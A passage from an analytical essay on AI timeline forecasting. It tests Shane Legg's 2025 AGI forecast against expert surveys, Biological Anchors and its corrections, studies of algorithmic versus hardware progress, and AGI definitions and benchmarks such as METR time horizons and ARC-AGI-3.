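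One way to represent real uncertainty about the exponent is to spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten, so that a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. The chance of human-level AI within 17 years of 2009 is then log10(17)/4, or 31%. That is lower than the chance of about one half on Legg's curve, but nobody who believed it would treat AI as a problem for later centuries. Aaronson's argument therefore counts against the precision of Legg's forecast but gives almost no support to a late date.

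### What experts said when asked

Surveys can show whether the people Legg knew were typical, but the answers depend a lot on whom the surveyors asked and exactly what they asked.

Forecasts for even a single, sharply defined problem can differ by centuries. Tyler reproduced a 1997 survey on when a program would become world champion at Go. The 28 people who gave a year had answers ranging from 2005 to 3000, with a median in the 2090s. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017, earlier than 24 of them had predicted and later than the other four had.

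The survey closest in time to Legg's post took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, an AGI research conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 participants, six of them doctoral students, about four milestones: passing as human in conversation, solving problems as well as a third-grade child, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. Most were optimistic that AGI would come fairly soon, and even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance that some of the milestones would arrive within a few decades. They disagreed about the order of the first three. One thought that Nobel-quality science would come before human-like conversation, because a machine that imitates a person has to hide its superior abilities. Most also doubted that $100 billion a year would speed up progress much, and many of them thought that progress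 depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, whose timing is especially hard to predict.

People who attend an AGI conference presumably expect more from AGI than other researchers do. Goertzel and colleagues cite a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Asked when computers could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Around the same time, 26 contributors to a volume on converging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, gave a median of 2085 for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain. They had a professional interest in futuristic technology, but an interest in AGI was not what brought them together. Legg gave dates after 2036 a probability of only 5%, so by his estimate both groups were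 very likely wrong.

Later surveys were much larger, and the dates moved closer.

| Survey | Who answered | What they dated | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging technologies, mid-2000s | 26 contributors | AI equivalent to the human brain | 2085 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
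| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A panel of AI experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The two rows for 2023 are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be hardly any later than the first, but it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists this gap among the problems with expert surveys, along with the chance that they overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. Most groups responded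 to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is some evidence that those who answered were representative of those invited, but a survey of AI researchers still leaves out people who thought the field unpromising and chose another one.

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart. ChatGPT was released between them. With a shift that large in one year, the forecast can't have been precise to within a decade.

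The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Their median forecast was an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happened, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80% but put the median date at 2047.

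The 80% matters when comparing this forecast with others. Multiplying by it gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between those years.

These answers can be converted to log-normal widths like Legg's. The experts' three dates, 13, 24 and 39 years away, give a width of about 0.8, or a factor of 2.3 either way. The 2023 researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies a width of about 1.4, or a factor of four. Group figures can be wider than any one member's because they may also include disagreement between members, but Shulman said Legg had to take disagreement among informed people into account. On this evidence, Legg's June 2011 answers, with a width of about 0.67, were near the narrow end of what he could defend, and the 0.35 behind his mode and mean was too narrow.

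### Do experts know better?

A wide spread of opinion matters less if a forecaster can tell which experts to trust. Armstrong and Sotala looked for such experts in a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year and sorted them by source. Experts had made 62, and journalists, writers and other non-experts had made 33.

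No category of prediction stood out, and experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. A third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The predictions did not show another commonly suspected bias, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 22% of those that could be tested for it fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

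Experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone who predicts the first human-level AI gets no feedback for decades, so there was reason to expect a poor result. Armstrong's method was also crude. He had to combine different definitions of AI and replace ranges with midpoints, so some of the disagreement may come from forecasters predicting different things. The method also could not show which dates were right. Still, if skill had made a large difference, the experts should have shown some agreement.

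In 2009 Legg's mode, 2025, was about 16 years away, at the edge of the range forecasters favour. But he had held to that date for a decade, while a forecaster who always says "twenty years" would by then have been predicting 2029. That counts in his favour, though it is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy.

Short-range forecasts do provide feedback, and the recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a narrower set of questions and reports better results.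 A group made up largely of junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040 gave mostly accurate median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research.

There is already some evidence about the accuracy of the 2026 panel's forecasts too. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long. The evaluator METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In an earlier round, a quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of 30% or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. The misses are a reason to move the panel's median for AGI earlier, but they give little indication of how far, because reaching a benchmark score or proving a theorem is a much narrower achievement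 than doing every non-physical job.

In November 2026, a small group that specialises in the subject forecast a much earlier date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work substantially. In August, the most bullish of them still gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. Such a system could exist well before one that outperforms professionals in every occupation, so the two forecasts are partly about different things. Even so, the 23-year gap between 2027 and the panel's 2050 is longer than the whole window Legg allowed himself in 2009.

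## How much of AI progress comes from algorithms rather than hardware?

Legg expected the date of human-level AI to depend on a few missing algorithms. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed nearly the opposite in the most influential forecast of the early 2020s. She supposed that the methods of 2020 would be enough if somebody could pay for a large enough training run, and that better algorithms would mainly make the run cheaper.

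These forecasts rely on two ways an algorithm can matter. It can be a building block, without which the system does not work at all, however much hardware is available. For example, a program with no means of learning from reward will never learn an Atari game from the score, however fast its computer. Or it can make a working system more efficient, in which case more hardware can make up for its absence. If a new method reduces the computation needed to train a model from 10^24 operations to 10^23, a lab that doesn't know the method can still build the model by doing ten times as much computing.

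Forecasters combine efficiency gains and hardware in a single quantity called effective compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines it, for the largest training run of the day, as

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The software term is how much one operation achieves compared with an operation in a base year. If one operation with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten with 2020 methods, a run of 10^25 operations in 2025 counts as 10^26 operations in 2020. This definition treats every algorithmic improvement as a multiplier, so it cannot represent a method that does something earlier methods could not do with any number of operations.

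### Biological Anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which became known as Biological Anchors, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Later writers have often treated this threshold as AGI, though the two are not quite the same.

Her first step was to estimate how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she made six guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. A guide to the report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists these values:

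| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Everything that animals' neurons have computed since they evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
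| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is very short for a network that predicts the next word, but could be years for one that runs a company. Cotra's short horizons last up to about 17 minutes, her medium ones up to 12 days and her long ones up to 32 years. Training compute is the network's operations per second of experience multiplied by the seconds of experience it needs, so a longer horizon means more compute. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

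Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen roughly a millionfold, and spending on the largest run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

Finally, she calculated for each year the probability that the affordable amount exceeded the required amount. It reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

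Davidson kept her estimates of the training requirement, but his median was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gave for her model. He allowed for more spending, AI that speeds up its own development, and developers who use enormous amounts of computing to run a trained system. He also stated the central assumption that AGI would come from improving and scaling up existing approaches, without a new paradigm.

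Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, agreed in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that this leaves a lot out. He wrote that the method treats computing power as the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't. Suitable training data could prove very hard to collect, or a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the huge training runs unnecessary. He used the report only to rule out extreme views. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more and had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%, whereas Legg had put the chance of AGI by then at about 95%.

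### Checking the growth rates

In February 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with the growth that Epoch AI had since measured. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander used Crox's results to explain why Cotra's date now looked too late. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold. They had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

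Dividing the totals by the algorithmic gains gives the growth in physical compute, which was about 2.8-fold in the forecasts and 3.6-fold in reality. (The total assumed in the forecasts was also 3.6-fold, by coincidence.) Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but they did not allow for developers training models for longer.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations. Twelve orders of magnitude more would be 10^35, near the middle of Cotra's range. If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, the number of years needed to reach 10^35 is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

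| Growth rates used | Growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both as measured | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting the error about algorithms moves the date 8.5 years earlier, compared with 3.7 years for hardware, so on these figures the error about algorithms mattered more than twice as much. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's model. At the assumed rate, it reaches the target in about 2042, ten years before her median, because it leaves out the slowdown in growth that she expected.

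The comparison also depends on which version of the forecast is corrected. Crox himself used the interactive version of Davidson's model, comparing its overall growth of 2.5-fold a year with a measured rate of about 12-fold. In that version, physical compute grew only about 1.9-fold a year, whereas Epoch had measured at least fourfold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at the model's overall rate, 16 with only the algorithms corrected and 17 with only the hardware corrected. The two errors lengthened the forecast by about the same amount, so Alexander overstated the role of algorithmic progress when he called it "where all the action was".

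The new growth rates explain only part of the change in the date. Alexander reports that Davidson's model, with Epoch's numbers, puts AGI in 2030. In Crox's calculation, those numbers moved the automation of the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change came from his judgement that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. If so, AGI would need about 2 × 10^32 effective operations instead of the 10^36 in the model. There is much less evidence for that judgement than for the growth rates.

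Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She based her figure for algorithms mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months, or about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet test a method on a transformative model. At 68%, the crossing would have taken 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for less than half of the 8.5-year error. The rest came from the study itself. Alexander argues that it measured an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for them.

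Some readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for such rates instead of a range. In the table, the crossing time would have varied from about 22 years at a rate of 30% a year to 13 years at 200%. With single values, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Alexander considered current in 2026.

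### Could the method foresee a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. A yearly percentage cannot describe a change like the one between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when several people could. Cotra had recognised this problem and distinguished steady improvement from a breakthrough that takes the training from impossible to broadly feasible, but a growth rate can represent only steady improvement.

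He also argued that the date would be earlier than hers whether or not deep learning was enough. Either deep learning would produce human-level AI soon, or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first. *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, notes that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. The argument is good but not conclusive, because if the median wait for a new paradigm is ten years and Lindy's rule holds, there is still a 25% chance that none arrives within thirty. The argument also requires that no further paradigm be needed after the new one.

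In 2026 Alexander defended Cotra on the first point and Yudkowsky on the second. He wrote that no paradigm shift had happened and that progress had mostly followed the scaling trends. He saw only two changes in those trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, and the length of task that AI could complete began to grow faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He thought the 2024 change was too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. But he thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before 2050, because deep learning was producing results quickly.

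A critic replied that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Each earlier generation of GPT models had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of the improvement had to come from something other than training compute. Reasoning models also let developers use more computing power after training, by having the model think for longer, which Cotra's forecast did not track. Another participant answered that the new method had provided about two years of progress almost for free but could not continue to do so, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

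A 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg favours Alexander. They calculated that moving to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (the computing used in a model's first, general stage of training), or about one year of progress at 10.7-fold growth a year. But an average like this can hide a building block that some problems require. If no affordable amount of pretraining would let a model solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the gain on that problem is far more than tenfold. The critic was right that the forecast lacked an important term, but the omission did not cause most of the error in its date.

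### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The most direct way to compare algorithms with hardware is to run new algorithms on old computers and old algorithms on new ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Three researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Nobody can repeat this with a modern language model, because training one on a computer from 1999 would take far too long.

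Cotra's main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), used a substitute for the swap. It fixed the result and measured how much computing each design needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, by including the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They calculated the computing each network used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in a pass through the data and the number of passes.

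EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it was 44 times as efficient. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over those seven years. The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

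Such a measurement can begin only once some system has reached the target. The factor of 44 therefore excludes AlexNet's own breakthrough, which no earlier network had matched with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. New capabilities are also what matters most for Legg's missing algorithms.

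For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to results that others had mostly published already. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, even when the real values stayed the same. If two models have the same size and amount of training text, but one came out three years later and has a lower loss, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

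They fitted this to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Even the low end of that range is well above the 1.3-fold in the earlier forecasts.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed. Because the gains multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms. If hardware improves a hundredfold and algorithms tenfold, algorithms account for a third of the thousandfold total.

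| Case | Growth in physical compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI experiments, 2012 to 2018 (Hernandez and Brown) | 300,000-fold | 25-fold | 20% |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | About 10^7-fold | 22,000-fold | 38% |
| Growth per year that Crox took from Epoch AI (as reported by Alexander) | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 46% |
| Growth per year in the earlier forecasts (as reported by Alexander) | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 20% |

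Physical compute contributed more than half in every row, and Ho and colleagues also concluded that it had mattered more than algorithms. But the rows cover different tasks and periods, so they don't show that algorithms' share has been rising. Much of the growth in physical compute came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, so better chips explain only part of it.

### Selection bias

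Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe, and that labs probably decide how much computing to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests.

If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. But the equation includes only the data, so it attributes the combined effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The error can also go the other way, because a lab with excellent algorithms may already be ahead of its rivals and see no need to pay for more data. The equation then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

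Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' data. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% when better algorithms went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (−0.5). He warns that the exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much labs differ.

He also found a hint about which error is more likely. When researchers keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the data, they get about 0.37 for β, the exponent that determines how quickly more data reduces the loss. Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so their rate could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would have grown by about 12% a year instead of 180%, slower than even Cotra assumed.

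A correction that large is hard to accept. Whitfill calls it a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. Hernandez and Brown avoided this bias by training the networks themselves, and still found about 70% a year on a task that was probably easy. The note gives better support for widening the published interval around the rate than for making so large a correction.

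### Gains that depend on scale

A deeper problem arises if an algorithm's advantage changes with the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation that allowed for this, and some fitted the data almost as well as their preferred one. Old results alone could not settle whether the advantage changes with size, so a group at MIT ran experiments.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed 22,000-fold. They began by removing the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most had saved less than half of the computing, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the standard network for text before the transformer, gave a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Even with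 generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, the total stayed below a hundredfold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened as the models improved, whereas the smaller improvements made since 2017 gave about the same advantage at every size.

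A second gain that depends on scale came from better balancing a model's size against its training data. In an influential 2020 rule, OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra computing into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. Following the older rule wastes little computing in a small training run but more and more as runs grow.

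Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a training run of about 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023. They estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to transformers, 3.7-fold from the better balance and 2.6-fold from everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would provide in ten years. The 352-fold estimate could change a lot, because they had to extrapolate a long way from small models and because developers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. The finding that larger runs gain more is more certain than the size of the gains.

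This makes a yearly rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Suppose a new design's efficiency advantage over an old one triples whenever the training run becomes ten times as large. A lab that adopts the new design and then increases its computing tenfold every year will measure a threefold algorithmic gain every year relative to the old design, even if nobody invents anything else. It will measure no gain relative to a recent model of the new design. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the efficiency of one series of models grows 63% a year measured against LSTMs and not at all measured against standard transformers.

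Hardware and algorithmic progress then can't be cleanly separated. The table of crossing times includes corrections to only one of the two growth rates, which assumes that each would have stayed the same without the other. If algorithms improved threefold a year without any growth in physical compute, they would cross twelve orders of magnitude in about 25 years. But if much of the gain appears only because training runs keep getting larger, that gain would shrink or disappear once the runs stopped growing. Part of what Alexander counts as an error about algorithms may therefore be another effect of the rush to build data centres.

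Scale also limits what researchers can discover. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones. A researcher in 2009 could have tested such an algorithm, seen no improvement and dropped it. Nobody could have known with the computers of the time whether someone had already tried one of Legg's missing algorithms.

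## Did human-level AI arrive around 2025?

The year Legg thought most likely, 2025, has passed, and people who follow AI closely still disagree about whether his forecast came true. Much of the disagreement is about how to define AGI, which arrived before 2025 by a loose standard but may be decades away by the strictest. Legg did not set a standard in 2009, but he has since given one.

### Legg's own threshold

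In December 2025 Legg described a scale with two main stages, The Decoder reported. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg repeated his even odds for 2028, this time for minimal AGI. He expected full AGI three to six years later, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

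He also tightened the test he had described to Patel. Testers now get months to search for a typical human task that the system can't do, with full access to every detail of how it works. Suppose a system still fails one ordinary task in a thousand. Testers who picked tasks at random would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one. Testers who can see inside the system can choose tasks it is likely to fail, so they should need far fewer. This makes the test much harder to pass by training than a fixed exam. However, a pass means little unless the testers searched hard for failures.

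No AI system from 2025 would have passed ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It places the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that humans scored 100% and the leading models all scored under 1%. Those models were newer than any available in 2025.

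The gap closed within six months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The foundation rightly warns that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, since Legg's searchers would then try another task.

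Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI and that he still gave minimal AGI even odds by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He has given 2028 even odds for fifteen years. The passage of those years without AGI would by itself have moved his 2011 median to about 2037, so by keeping to 2028 he is in effect assuming that recent progress has brought the date forward by about nine years.

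Legg later picked a threshold for human-level AI that makes his most likely year wrong. This is a reason to take it seriously as a reading of what he meant, because a forecaster who picks a threshold afterwards can usually find one that makes the forecast come true.

### Levels and scores

Other definitions measure degrees of AGI. In 2023 Legg and colleagues at DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, published *Levels of AGI*, which separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A general system gets its level from its performance on most cognitive tasks:

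| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so the comparison for written English is with fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging, and if that level is enough to count as AGI, then AGI had arrived by 2023.

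Competent is the level closest to "roughly human", but unlike Legg's test, it requires success at only most tasks, so a model could be Competent and still fail at something any teenager can do. The leading models of late 2026 may well be Competent. But *Levels of AGI* did not include a list of tasks, so two people can reasonably give the same model different levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% is AGI.

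| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

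The project's page lists scores for only these two models, so nobody knows what a model from late 2026 would score. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace it would reach 100% around the start of 2029, close to Legg's date for minimal AGI. But this extrapolation assumes that every ability improves, and the score for storing memories did not change. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought 100% unlikely within a year.

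Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 44%. Leaving memory storage out would raise its score to 63%. Neither change affects the conclusion about 2025. The choice could matter a great deal later, because with equal weights a system could score 90% without being able to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would have a form of amnesia.

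A score of 100% also requires more than the definition suggests, because it means mastering every ability on the list, which many people with degrees haven't done. Some of the tests are also peripheral. For example, one speed test measures how many circles someone can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds, and it's hard to believe that whether a machine has general intelligence should depend on that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a more serious gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether a system has to act on its own or only answer when prompted.

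### What models could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of how well models work on their own is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the record was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

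A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is a little over six doublings away. If the trend held, models would reach it in autumn 2028. A model with that horizon would be remarkable, but it would still differ from human-level AI in several ways.

Reliability matters because few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, which follow a similar trend, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. According to the same page, scores drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

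The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The speed of progress is better established than the level AI has reached. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

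Real work is a harder test of AI than benchmarks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability and the companies measured a different mix of tasks. Even if the ratios are five times too high, a model that can do days of benchmark work would manage only some hours of messy real work.

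Results from METR's newer tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which probably explains much of the gap. But most people could not design a useful AI evaluation either, so these failures are stronger evidence against full AGI than against minimal AGI.

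Ordinary computer use is a better guide to what most people can do. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra is still well short of dependable at this, but it is far ahead of models from the start of the decade.

Physical skills are the easiest examples to find of things that people do without effort and machines do badly. Definitions of human-level AI also differ most over whether to count them. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to measure the mind, not the body. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a tracker kept by one consultant, includes them. The consultant raised it to 98%, a figure based on personal judgement, in July 2026, after Google DeepMind presented a system that controls a humanoid robot's whole body. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once proposed that a machine should be able to walk into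 a strange house and make a cup of coffee, and a robot that did this reliably would impress more people than a two-point rise in the tracker.

### Who says AGI is here

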